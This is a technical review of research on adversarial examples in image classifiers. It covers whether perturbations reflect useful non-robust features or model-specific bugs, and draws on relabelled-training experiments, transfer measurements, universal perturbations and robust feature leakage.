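In a transfer test, the receiving model has trained on ordinary pictures, in which visible shapes and faint patterns indicate the same class, so it could rely mostly on the shapes. The new network in this experiment could not, because the random-target set gives it almost nothing useful to learn except the perturbations. The experiment therefore shows that the source model's perturbations contain a signal that another network can learn and that generalises to ordinary pictures. Premise 3 requires that a normally trained network use the same signal, which the experiment does not show.

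The shifted-target set is closer to normal training because visible content also predicts every training label. The new network still relied more on the perturbations, and Engstrom and colleagues take this as evidence that networks can rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones in natural settings. PGD, however, adjusts each picture until the source model classifies it as the target with high confidence, so the non-robust signal may be stronger and more consistent than in any normal photograph. A network that relies on this signal more than on visible shapes may not do so when the signal is as weak as it is in ordinary data.

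Nakkiran drew a practical consequence from the shifted-target result. Training does not use the meaning of class names, so moving every label back by one class should change only the names of the network's answers. Every training picture then has its correct label again. A picture of a dog is labelled "dog" and differs from the original only by an imperceptible perturbation towards "frog". But the trained network should give ordinary test pictures the label of the previous class 43.7% of the time, calling cats birds and dogs deer. Its accuracy on these pictures should be only 16.2%, the shifted-label accuracy in the original experiment. Someone able to alter every training picture imperceptibly could therefore ruin a classifier without changing any labels. As evidence about normal training, this version has the same weakness as the original, because the network again learns from pictures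 to which PGD has added an unusually strong signal.

### Repetitions on CIFAR-10 and simpler pictures

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and obtained 62.0% with the random-target set and 33.4% with the shifted-target set. The first figure is very close to the original. The second is ten points lower, though still more than three times chance, and Nakkiran also found lower figures for the shifted-target set in 2019. Differences in training may partly explain this. Crawford and colleagues' usual CIFAR-10 recipe includes flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, whereas Ilyas and colleagues settled on no augmentation for this set after their search. The shifted-target set may be more sensitive to such choices than the random-target set, because it contains two opposing signals and a modest change in training could favour one of them.

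Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, report higher accuracies of 92% on MNIST, 54% on Fashion-MNIST and 77% on CIFAR-10 for networks trained only on adversarial examples with wrong labels. Their theory drops the earlier requirement that training pictures be nearly at right angles to one another and allows any distribution of data, but it requires a very wide hidden layer, whose width grows at least with the square of the number of pixel values. They prove that a perturbation computed from a single gradient step is then approximately a weighted sum of all the training pictures, each with the sign of its label. One perturbation can therefore contain information about the whole training set, even though PGD applied it to a single picture.

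They also prove that a network trained on perturbations gives the same answer as the normally trained one on a test picture if the simplified scores that the theory assigns to the two networks have the same sign and are both far enough from zero. Larger perturbations, more pixel values and more training pictures all make the distance requirement easier to meet. The theorem covers only two classes and doesn't guarantee high accuracy on any particular dataset.

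In their earlier paper, the same researchers replaced the photographs in the second training set with images of uniform random noise. They added the perturbations to these images and labelled each one with its target. Networks trained on them classified natural pictures accurately without having seen one during training. This rules out one simple way visible content could help, where a frog picture relabelled "horse" happens to have a horse in the background.

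Ilyas and colleagues had tried a different method, also starting from either photographs or noise. They altered each starting picture until the source model's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to a second picture, then gave the altered picture the second picture's label. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 87.7% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and Crawford and colleagues obtained 81.5% with the same method. Starting from noise gave 45.6%. Copying a whole set of hidden values probably transmits more detail than pushing towards a class, which would explain why the accuracy from photographs is so much higher than 63.3%. But this method keeps pixel values within their normal range without limiting the total change, so it is weaker evidence about small perturbations.

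### Medical images

The original experiments used photographs of animals and vehicles. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target version on five MedMNIST datasets, which include CT scans, X-rays, ultrasound images and microscope images of tissue. They used a WideResNet, another convolutional design, on 32-by-32-pixel images. They perturbed only the training images that the source model classified correctly, using 100 steps of PGD and an L-infinity limit of 4/255. For each dataset, they tried 32 combinations of training settings and chose among them by validation accuracy.

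All five new networks scored well above chance. Mouton and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, so that a common class doesn't dominate the result. On PathMNIST, which contains tissue images, the new network reached 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.55% for a normally trained network. On PneumoniaMNIST, which contains chest X-rays in two classes, it reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. An adversarially trained network scored only two points higher on the same X-rays, at 83.68%.

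With only two classes, the rule for drawing targets determines whether an image's visible content predicts its new label. If the draw can return the true class, half of the images keep their correct label and visible content is uninformative. If it can't, every label is reversed, and the random-target set becomes a shifted-target set. Mouton and colleagues describe the visible features as uncorrelated with the new labels, which fits the first rule. Their study has no separate shifted-target set, so it does not exclude leakage in the way the CIFAR-10 experiments do.

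Mouton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Accuracy rose slightly on some datasets and fell by more on others, but stayed well above chance on all of them. When they attacked the new networks directly, the networks misclassified almost every image. Reliance on non-robust features would produce this result, but the normally trained networks were just as fragile, so it doesn't show that the new networks used only those features. They also tested the new networks on images with added noise, blur or changes in contrast, and most scored only slightly above chance. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where performance remained strong.

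## Do the perturbations that transfer also teach?

In the experiments that measure both, perturbations that transfer well usually also make useful training data, and perturbations designed not to transfer teach a new network almost nothing. The connection matters because relabelled training alone doesn't show whether normally trained networks use the signal, and targeted transfer alone doesn't show whether the pattern those networks respond to predicts anything. If the same features cause both results, strengthening or weakening them should change transfer and learning together.

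### Five architectures and one source model

Ilyas and colleagues looked for this connection by comparing five architectures. They trained a network of each architecture on the shifted-target set computed on a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary pictures. They also measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled a separate, normally trained network of the same architecture. Architectures with higher accuracy after training on the shifted-target set also tended to be fooled more often.

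In the original plot, any wrong answer counted as a transfer. At Nakkiran's suggestion, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the measurement with targeted attacks, counting only answers that matched the chosen class, and found the same pattern.

With only five architectures, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.9 would run from about 0.09 to 0.99. The architectures are also not independent samples, because designers of image networks borrow heavily from one another.

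Similarity to the source model is a confound. A design close to ResNet-50 may process pictures similarly, which would make it both respond to ResNet-50's perturbations and learn from them easily. But similarity can't produce the pattern without some useful features. If two designs shared only a useless quirk, it would raise transfer but leave accuracy on ordinary pictures at chance. Similarity is therefore more relevant to why networks share features than to whether they do.

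A more serious problem is that architectures differ in general ability. Some may learn more from any difficult training set, and some may be easier to fool with any perturbation. If these were the same architectures, the plot would look the same even if the ResNet-50's particular features played no special role. Repeating the comparison with a different source model would help separate these explanations, because a ranking that depends on matching features should change with the source. Some of the differences between architectures may also come from how well the training settings suited each one.

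### Perturbations that fool a single ResNet-18

Nakkiran changed the perturbations and kept the architecture fixed, which avoids most of these problems. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the source model f, and ten more from different random starting weights as an ensemble, f₁ to f₁₀. Standard PGD lowers the source model's loss for the target class t. Nakkiran's attack lowers the sum of two losses:

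L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where y is the original class. For a dog perturbed towards "airplane", the first term pushes the source model towards "airplane" and the second keeps the other ten networks at "dog". The rest of the procedure is ordinary PGD.

The idea behind the attack is that the gradient towards "airplane" has two components. One changes the picture in ways that distinguish real airplane pictures from real dog pictures, such as making the background bluer. The other makes changes that this one network happens to be sensitive to, but that don't correspond to differences between natural pictures. The gradients of separately trained networks should share the first component but not the second. If the attack penalises every change that moves the other networks away from "dog", mainly the second component should remain.

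The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the class in question. The size of its gradient with respect to the score for "dog" is proportional to one minus that probability. When an ensemble network is 99% sure of "dog", the second term has little effect, but when the probability falls to 50%, the gradient is fifty times larger. The second term therefore resists the perturbation mainly when it starts to affect the other networks.

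Nakkiran measured transfer on a newly trained ResNet-18 outside the ensemble. He then built shifted-target sets with both attacks, trained new networks on them, and tested the networks on ordinary pictures.

| Attack | Fools the source model | Targeted transfer | Accuracy after relabelled training | Shifted-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, standard PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
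| L-infinity, Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, standard PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's attack | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack fools its source model almost as reliably as PGD does, but it hardly transfers. A network that gets 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures wrong would give any particular wrong class about 0.6% of the time, so transfer rates of 0.8% and 1.7% mean almost no transfer. The attack forces the ten ensemble networks to keep the original class. It didn't constrain the fresh network, yet transfer to that network was still low, so the ten seem to represent ResNet-18s in general quite well. This experiment didn't test whether they also represent other architectures.

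The accuracies of 2.5% and 2.8% are below the 10% expected from guessing because the networks mostly learned to match visible content with the shifted labels. With the L-infinity version, the new network predicted the shifted class 75.9% of the time, leaving an average of 2.7% for each of the other nine classes. The true class got 2.5%, so there is no sign that the network favoured it. Even these few correct answers may be ordinary confusions. Deer are labelled "dog" in the shifted-target set, so a network that has learned only from visible content will label a dog "dog" if it mistakes it for a deer.

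### Differences from the original experiment

Nakkiran's figures for standard PGD also differ from those of Ilyas and colleagues, whose network reached 43.7% accuracy and 16.2% shifted-label accuracy. His L2 limit was 2.5, while theirs was 0.5. The larger limit allows an average change of about 11.5 out of 255 in each colour value, so his perturbations may alter features that count as robust under the smaller limit. He also ran a tenth as many PGD steps.

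With standard L-infinity PGD, Nakkiran's network predicted the shifted class more often than the true one, by 40.4% to 23.7%. The original experiment had found the opposite, and Engstrom and colleagues relied on that result in their reply to Nakkiran, who had suggested that PGD perturbations leak features of the target class. They argued that if this leakage were small, a network trained on the shifted-target set would still mainly associate visible content with the labels, and theirs did not. Nakkiran's network did, so networks trained on shifted-target sets do not always favor non-robust features. Whether they do seems to depend on the attack and the training settings.

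The standard and non-transferring L-infinity sets contain the same photographs with the same labels, and differ only in their perturbations. Training on the standard set led to 23.7% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for the non-transferring set. The network must therefore have learned something about the true classes from the standard perturbations, even though visible content had more influence.

### Two readings of the same numbers

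Nakkiran concluded that features and bugs both exist, and that the search method determines which kind of adversarial example an attacker finds. Standard PGD finds features (World 2), but bugs (World 1) are also plentiful if an attacker searches for them.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that the new examples were bugs. But stopping the examples from transferring had also stopped them from teaching, and they took this as stronger evidence that transfer comes from features that generalise. They added Nakkiran's set to their plot of the five architectures and found that it fitted the trend line.

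The two readings are compatible, since one concerns what kinds of adversarial example exist and the other concerns what distinguishes them. However, the extra point on the plot is only modest support. Unperturbed pictures would also show almost no transfer or learning, so a point there tells us little about the relationship at intermediate values. A set with intermediate transfer would have been a harder test. Nakkiran's two standard PGD sets provide some evidence of this kind, because the L2 version both transfers more and teaches more than the L-infinity version. But the L2 perturbations can also be larger, which alone could raise both figures.

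We can divide a perturbation into a shared part that other ResNet-18s respond to and a private part that only the source model responds to. Nakkiran's attack is meant to leave only the private part. Learning disappears along with transfer, so the private part evidently contains little that helps a new network classify ordinary images, and the useful signal in a standard PGD perturbation must be somewhere in the shared part. This conclusion requires both the transfer results and the relabelled training.

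Some of the shared part may still not be useful. Suppose all ResNet-18s also have the same accidental overlap between stored features, and PGD exploits it. Nakkiran's attack would suppress that overlap along with the useful features, because it penalises any pattern that changes the ensemble's output, whether or not the pattern predicts a class in real photographs. So we can't tell from the experiment how much of the original 52.1% transfer came from useful patterns. Perturbations that transferred well but taught nothing would be evidence that useless patterns account for a large share of the transfer.

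### Are the shared features gone, or only masked?

This argument assumes that Nakkiran's attack does not change the shared features of the target class. The attack's second term requires only that the ensemble keep classifying the image as "dog". The attack can do this either by adding no frog evidence that the other networks would respond to, or by adding such evidence and outweighing it with extra evidence for "dog". In the second case, the frog features would still be in the image, but masked.

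An example with made-up numbers shows the difference. All the networks start with a score of 1 for dog and 0 for frog, and they share a dog coordinate and a frog coordinate. The source model also has a private frog coordinate. Each coordinate has a weight of 10.

| Perturbation | Shared dog | Shared frog | Private frog | Source model's scores | Other networks' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | dog 1, frog 2 | dog 1, frog 2 |
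| Shared frog feature left out | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | dog 1, frog 2 | dog 1, frog 0 |
| Shared frog feature masked | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | dog 3, frog 4 | dog 3, frog 2 |

The last two perturbations fool only the source model, so a transfer test can't distinguish them. Yet the masked perturbation raises the shared frog coordinate exactly as much as the standard one.

The loss doesn't rule out masking. The second term has a small gradient while the ensemble is confident, which favours leaving the frog features out. But once the source model confidently predicts "frog", the first term's gradient becomes small too. PGD's steps have a fixed size, so the remaining steps follow whichever gradient is larger, and some may strengthen "dog" in the ensemble. Nakkiran mentions an alternative that subtracts the ensemble's average gradient for the target class from the source model's, without using the original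 class. It works well when the perturbation limit is small, but he chose the other version because it was easier to optimise at larger limits.

Nakkiran's shifted-target sets also can't show whether the attack left out the frog features or masked them. Every picture labelled "frog" in these sets shows a dog, so extra dog evidence would make it easier for a new network to learn to label dogs as frogs. Shifted-label accuracy would rise from 40.4% to something like 75.9% in either case.

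The random-target set is a better test because the original class doesn't predict the label, so extra evidence for that class would only be noise. A masked frog feature would still be higher in pictures labelled "frog" than in the rest, so a new network could learn it. Crawford and colleagues built this set with Nakkiran's attack and also repeated his shifted-target version.

| Training set | Standard PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
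|---|---|---|
| Random-target set | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| Shifted-target set | 33.4% | 7.8% |

With random targets, accuracy fell to 1.3 points above the 10% expected from guessing. This is the strongest evidence against masking as the main explanation, although Crawford and colleagues made the set only for completeness and don't discuss masking. The gap is larger than sampling error on 10,000 test pictures would normally produce, so a little useful signal may have survived. Crawford and colleagues warn that non-robust features may still leak into examples made this way and could be hard to remove completely. The 7.8% for the shifted-target set is higher than Nakkiran's figures, but without the matching shifted-label accuracy it is hard to tell whether it reflects leftover signal or more ordinary confusion between classes.

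### Can relabelled training detect a masked feature?

New networks can sometimes learn a feature while a stronger one competes with it. If they never could, the 11.3% would mean little. Waseda and colleagues perturbed pictures towards two wrong classes at once, one for each of two networks. The attack succeeded for more than 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures, so the first network's class usually failed to transfer to the second network. When the two networks were both ResNet-18s with the same starting weights, new ResNet-18s trained on these pictures reached 50.1% accuracy with the first network's classes as labels and 59.2% with the second's. New VGG-16s reached 54.1% and 58.9%.

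So a perturbation aimed at a class can fail to transfer to a particular network and still teach that class in training. This is a counterexample to any strict rule that perturbations must transfer in order to teach. It also makes the result of Crawford and colleagues more informative, because training with random labels recovered a useful signal in one case and almost none in the other. The two attacks differ in an important way, though. Waseda and colleagues tried to add features of both wrong classes and needed to mislead only two networks. Nakkiran's attack has to keep a whole ensemble predicting the original class, which leaves much less room for features that most networks would recognise.

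A set can still contain useful signal even if a network trained on it only reaches chance accuracy. A new VGG-16 learned well from one of Waseda and colleagues' sets, but a new ResNet-18 learned almost nothing from it. Repeating the random-target test with several architectures would strengthen the evidence against masking.

A new network trained on the non-transferring set might also learn only the source model's private pattern, which predicts every label, and miss a weak useful signal. A result from Crawford and colleagues makes this less likely. They made adversarial examples for 100 steps with an L-infinity limit of 16/255, then applied the same random augmentation that they use in training. The source model still assigned the target class to 95.1% of the standard PGD examples, but to only 3.9% of the non-transferring examples. It returned to the original class on 85.7% of the latter.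 A new network trained with the same augmentation should have difficulty using the private pattern, because a small crop or rotation usually stops the pattern from working even on the source model.

The same result is consistent with both masking and leaving out, because in either case destroying the private pattern would remove what pushes the source model towards "frog", and the model would go back to "dog". The result does show that these examples depend on a fragile arrangement of pixels, whereas the response to standard perturbations survives the changes that a network learns to ignore during training.

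### Universal perturbations transfer less and teach less

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, compared universal perturbations with standard ones. A universal perturbation has to push many different pictures towards the same target class, while a standard one has to work on only one picture. This comparison avoids the masking problem because neither attack contains a term for the original class. They computed both with PGD on a ResNet-18, mainly using a ten-class selection of ImageNet pictures and an L2 limit of 6.

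Universal perturbations transferred less than standard ones to another ResNet-18 and to a VGG-16, for all ten target classes. To make the comparison fair, Park and colleagues counted only pictures that the source model misclassified after the perturbation, and left out those that already belonged to the target class. They also built a random-target training set with each kind of perturbation. A new ResNet-18 trained on the standard set reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary pictures, and one trained on the universal set reached 23.2%, compared with 10% for guessing.

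Standard perturbations transfer better and teach networks more than universal ones, which a person looking at them would not expect. When magnified, universal perturbations contain recognisable pieces of the target class, such as dog heads, birds and the outlines of cars, and they still work after being shifted across the picture. Standard perturbations look like noise, and their success rate drops to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. (Crawford and colleagues' crops and rotations were a milder test because they moved the picture and the perturbation together.) A perturbation's usefulness to another network evidently does not come from looking like the target class to people.

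Park and colleagues also varied the number of pictures that share one perturbation. Accuracy after relabelled training was 74.5% with one picture, 57.1% with two, 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256, with a small rise at four. Checking whether transfer declined along with accuracy would be a good test of the connection between transfer and teaching, but they compared transfer only for standard and fully universal perturbations.

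The low accuracy may also have a simpler cause. When many pictures share a perturbation, the training set is less varied, and a new network can fit the labels by recognising a few repeated patterns. That could reduce learning even if each pattern were as useful as a standard one. The lack of variety wouldn't explain the lower transfer, because the receiving models never train on the perturbed pictures. The lower transfer would need a separate explanation, whereas weaker use of shared non-robust features would explain both results.

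*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) again links the two measures. It studies networks trained with different kinds of objective, and describes non-robust features that stop being useful under another objective and attacks that hardly transfer from one objective to another.

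## How many adversarial examples work only on the model they were made for?

On CIFAR-10, the share of adversarial examples that work only on the model they were made for depends mostly on how large the perturbations are. Crawford and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with standard targeted PGD, whereas Nakkiran had deliberately built model-specific examples. When no colour value could change by more than 1/255, 64.3% of the successful perturbations barely affected other ResNet-50s. At a limit of 8/255, the share was 0.2%.

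### Scoring a perturbation by its effect on other networks

The measure takes five steps:

1. Train a network and attack it with targeted PGD, keeping only the perturbations that change its answer.
2. Train four more networks with the same architecture, data and settings, each from different random starting weights.
3. Average the four networks' class probabilities on the original picture, and do the same for the perturbed picture.
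4. Calculate the distance between the two averages.
5. Divide it by the typical distance between two ordinary pictures, one from the original class and one from the class that the attacked network now gives.

If a perturbation makes the attacked network classify an image of a dog as a frog, a score of 1 means that the perturbation changed the other networks' output as much as replacing the image with one of a real frog would, and a score near 0 means that it barely changed their output.

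Step 4 uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard way to compare two lists of probabilities p and q. With m as the average of the two lists,

JS(p, q) = √( ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ) )

The distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no class in common. Step 5 is there because more confident networks produce larger distances between classes.

Crawford and colleagues report how many perturbations score below 0.10, which is a strict threshold. Suppose the four networks are certain that a picture shows a dog, and the typical distance between dogs and frogs is close to 1. If their average probability for "dog" drops from 100% to 98%, the score is 0.10. If one of the four changed its answer, the score would be at least 0.25. A perturbation can therefore score well above 0.10 without fooling any of the four, so the share below 0.10 probably understates how many examples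 fool only their source model.

The score also counts changes in output that don't favour the target class. If all four networks went from certain of "dog" to 60% "dog" and 40% "cat", the score would be about 0.49, although all four would still answer "dog" and the probability of the target, "frog", wouldn't have risen. So the 0.2% at 8/255 doesn't mean that 99.8% of the perturbations transferred. With the same limit but a different architecture and fewer PGD steps, Nakkiran found a targeted transfer rate of 52.1%.

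### Results by perturbation size

The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that score below 0.10, with the network's accuracy under attack in brackets. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network towards weights whose loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly.

| Limit | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% (66.5%) | 27.8% (79.1%) | – |
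| 3/255 | 39.6% (3.7%) | 16.2% (7.5%) | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% (0.7%) | 3.8% (0.7%) | 42.8% (78.8%) |
| 8/255 | 0.2% (0.7%) | 0.2% (0.6%) | 36.6% (61.6%) |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% (14.2%) |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% (1.4%) |

These are shares of successful attacks, and the number of successes varies a lot between rows. The standard network classifies 94.1% of unperturbed pictures correctly, so at 1/255 the attack succeeds on about 28% of the test pictures, and low-scoring examples make up roughly 18% of all pictures. At 3/255 the attack succeeds on about 90% of pictures, and low-scoring examples make up about 36% of all pictures. Their number therefore doubles between 1/255 and 3/255, even though their share of successes falls. At 5/255 they make up about 14% of all pictures.

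By the same arithmetic, low-scoring examples make up about 4% of all pictures for the adversarially trained network, compared with 14% for the standard network. At 5/255, a larger share of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network score low (42.8%, compared with 14.5%), but far fewer attacks succeed, lowering its accuracy only from 87.8% to 78.8%. Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects against model-specific examples as well as encouraging robust features.

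The share fell similarly on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255 for a standard ResNet-18. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had already reported that larger perturbations transferred more often between two Inception v3 networks with different starting weights. That study also counted only perturbations that fooled the source model.

### A different weakness, or less of the same one?

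Crawford and colleagues argue that an attacker needs a smaller perturbation to exploit one network's defects than to change features of the data. Once the perturbation limit allows both, PGD mostly changes the features, because predictive features have shaped the network's loss throughout training.

But small perturbations could also score low because they change shared features only a little. Suppose each of the four other networks gives "dog" a final score 8 points above "frog", a probability of 99.97%. If a perturbation halves this lead in all four, each still gives "dog" a probability of 98.2%, and the perturbation scores only about 0.09. If the attacked network started with a smaller lead, the same perturbation could fool it and would then count as model-specific.

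Waseda and colleagues found an extreme case of this kind with two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, that look for the smallest perturbation able to fool the source model. The resulting examples hardly transferred to other networks, or even to the source model as it was at epoch 80 of 100. Two versions of one network so late in training presumably share most of their features, so this failure to transfer is weak evidence that the perturbations contain no features. The failure also fits the small gap that Tramèr and colleagues measured between two models' boundaries, because a perturbation of minimum size would often be too small to cross it.

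The 64.3% at 1/255 may therefore underestimate how many examples fool only their source model and overestimate how many contain no shared features.

### Does a low score identify a useless pattern?

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer because networks share features of the data. Crawford and colleagues assume this in their measure, so high scores can't be evidence for it. A useless pattern that all ResNet-50s happened to share would also score high.

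They support the assumption with two checks on Nakkiran's non-transferring attack. First, a new network trained on examples made with the attack learned almost nothing. Second, after random flips, crops and colour changes, the source model usually assigned these examples to their original class again, whereas ordinary adversarial examples nearly always kept their target class. Crawford and colleagues suggest that the second test could serve as a measure, although the result would depend on how strong the changes are.

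Both checks leave out the low-scoring examples that standard PGD finds at 1/255, which are the ones behind the headline figure. The ordinary examples that kept their target class had a limit of 16/255, where hardly any would score low, and the others came from an attack designed to prevent transfer. A more direct test would train a new network on only the low-scoring examples from 1/255, labeled with their target classes. If that network classified ordinary pictures well above chance, many of the supposedly model-specific perturbations would contain useful features.

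### Four networks of one design

The choice of comparison networks also affects the score. Crawford and colleagues justify theirs partly by citing *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, by Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, who compared the classes that networks assign across planes in the space of pictures, each passing through three CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks of the same design that differed only in their starting weights assigned very similar classes across these planes, especially if they were convolutional. Vision transformers, fully connected networks and MLP-Mixer, another non-convolutional design, differed substantially from convolutional networks and from one another. A pattern that shifts the outputs of four ResNet-50s might therefore reflect how convolutional networks process pictures, and using only ResNet-50s can't rule this out.

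In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) counted how many different perturbations of an MNIST picture an attacker needs to fool a given share of a group of networks. They compared a group whose networks differed only in starting weights, a group whose networks also differed in training data and settings, and a group that mixed architectures as well. At an L-infinity limit of 0.05, the group with mixed architectures required substantially more perturbations than either of the others. Adding other architectures to Crawford and colleagues' ensemble would therefore probably lower many scores.

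Four networks are also a small sample. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes an experiment that used one VGG-19 network as the source for attacks on 100 others. It reports that different perturbations of the same picture fooled different sets of networks. If a perturbation fools one in five such networks, there is a 41% chance that it fools none of four chosen at random. Some perturbations that seem to work only on the network they were made for may therefore fool others that weren't tested.

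### Sharpness

Crawford and colleagues also plotted how the loss for the target class changes when a perturbed picture moves slightly in random directions. In their examples, a small move sharply raised the loss for a low-scoring picture, while the loss for a high-scoring picture changed about as little as it does for an ordinary photograph. This fits the result with flips and crops, but the plots show individual examples rather than an average over the test set.

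In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found that the boundary between a picture and its adversarial version is more curved than the boundary between two ordinary pictures, and that adversarial training flattens both. They didn't separate perturbations that transfer to other models from those that don't, so their results don't show how many work on only one model.

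If sharpness causes model-specific weaknesses, training that reduces sharpness should remove them. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced such a method to improve accuracy on new data. At each step, the method finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

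Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that the method also helps against small attacks. In one comparison, accuracy under attack rose from 3.4% to 25.4%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures also rose slightly. They attributed this to the network learning more robust features. A layer multiplies its input by its weights, so a network that tolerates small changes to the weights should also tolerate some changes to the input. They proved that in a simple task with one robust feature and many weak ones, the method shifts weight towards the robust feature, but the predicted shift is small. Allowing weight changes of up to 0.3 increases the robust feature's relative weight by about 6%.

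Crawford and colleagues dispute this explanation. In their results, the method cut the share of low-scoring examples at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. If its accuracy on unperturbed pictures was also about 94%, low-scoring examples fell from 18% of all pictures to 4%, while higher-scoring ones stayed at 10% or 11%. We would expect this pattern from a method that removes one network's defects and leaves its features alone.

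They then searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled each network, using gradients only from the other four networks so that the attack could not exploit a flaw unique to its target. The average L-infinity size was 0.013 (about 3/255) with standard training. Sharpness-aware minimisation gave the same average, so by this measure it did not make the features more robust. For adversarially trained networks, the average was 0.051 (about 13/255).

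The method also makes separately trained networks more alike, which weakens the comparison. Somepalli and colleagues found that agreement between ResNet-18s rose from 83.7% to 87.2% when they used it. Greater similarity would raise the scores and also make it easier to fool one network with gradients from the others. The equal averages of 0.013 could therefore hide a modest gain in robustness, though probably one much smaller than adversarial training produces.

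### Black and white squares

Nakkiran designed a task in which networks become vulnerable to adversarial examples even though the data contain no non-robust features. Each picture is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1. Each value also has random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the pictures have the wrong label. A classifier that only checks whether a picture is mostly dark or light would withstand any change of less than 0.9 per value. The noise is unrelated to the label, so no faint pattern in the pixels helps predict the label.

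Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 noisy black or white pictures, some of them mislabelled, until it gave the assigned label, right or wrong, for 99.9% of them. A change of 0.01 per value, one two-hundredth of the distance from black to white, then flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The network had still been robust after one pass through the training set. In Nakkiran's explanation, the network first learns the simple rule and then has to memorise the exceptions. A white picture labelled "black" differs from its correctly labelled neighbours only in its pixel noise, so the network's answer must change very steeply between almost identical pictures.

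This could plausibly cause the sharp dips that Crawford and colleagues found. Foret and colleagues also report that sharpness-aware minimisation makes training more robust to wrong labels. It might therefore prevent the fragility here, but neither group tried it on the squares.

Nakkiran measured transfer only on CIFAR-10, not on the squares, so the squares example proves that a network can be fragile without useful non-robust features, but not that such fragility stays within one network. Two networks trained on the same 10,000 pictures have to memorise the same wrong labels, and their steep regions might be in the same places. If they were, perturbations would transfer and score high on Crawford and colleagues' measure without changing any useful feature. Training the second network on a fresh sample of squares would show whether the transfer came from the shared wrong labels. The task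 has only two classes, so every error is also a targeted success. Testing whether networks give the same wrong answer when several are possible would require more classes.

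## Could the relabelled images teach something other than non-robust features?

The random-target set also teaches a network some robust features, so the 63.3% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues obtained with it on CIFAR-10 is not purely evidence of non-robust ones. The shifted-target set largely avoids this problem. Another objection to both sets is that the perturbations come from a trained network, so a new network might just be learning to imitate it. Imitation probably does happen, but it can raise accuracy on ordinary pictures only if the new network learns something useful for classifying them.

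### Leakage of robust features

A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, but it can shift one slightly, and with random targets a network can learn from the shift. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, when an attack can change it by at most 0.1. No attack can push a cat below 0.9, so the feature is robust. If the label "cat" counts as +1 and "dog" as −1, the attack has these effects:

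| Picture | Label and target | Feature after the attack | Feature × label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cat | dog | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | cat | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | dog | −1.1 | 1.1 |

Random targets make all four rows equally common. Before the attack, the products in the last column would be 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average zero. After the attack, they average 0.1. This correlation is weak, but with 50,000 training pictures, chance alone would typically produce an average of only about 0.004. A network could therefore learn from an invisible change that high values of a visible feature go with "cat", and it would then classify ordinary cats and dogs correctly.

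If every label is wrong, as in a shifted-target set with two classes, only the two middle rows remain, and the average is −0.9. A network that relied on this feature would then classify cats as dogs.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a classifier could learn this way on CIFAR-10. The test needed features that are provably robust, so Goh took the ten class scores of a linear model trained to resist attacks. Each score is a weighted sum of pixel values, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, and a perturbation with an L2 length of at most ε can lower it by at most ε‖w‖. For two classes, this gives the worst case exactly:

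E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε‖w‖

The feature is robust if its ordinary usefulness is at least ε‖w‖, which is easy to check. Goh used ε = 0.25 and also checked that, for at least 80% of test images, no perturbation up to that size changed the linear model's prediction.

Goh then trained new linear classifiers on the two relabelled sets, giving them only these ten scores for each picture. On ordinary test pictures, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, the classifier trained on the random-target set reached 23.5% and the one trained on the shifted-target set reached 6.81%.

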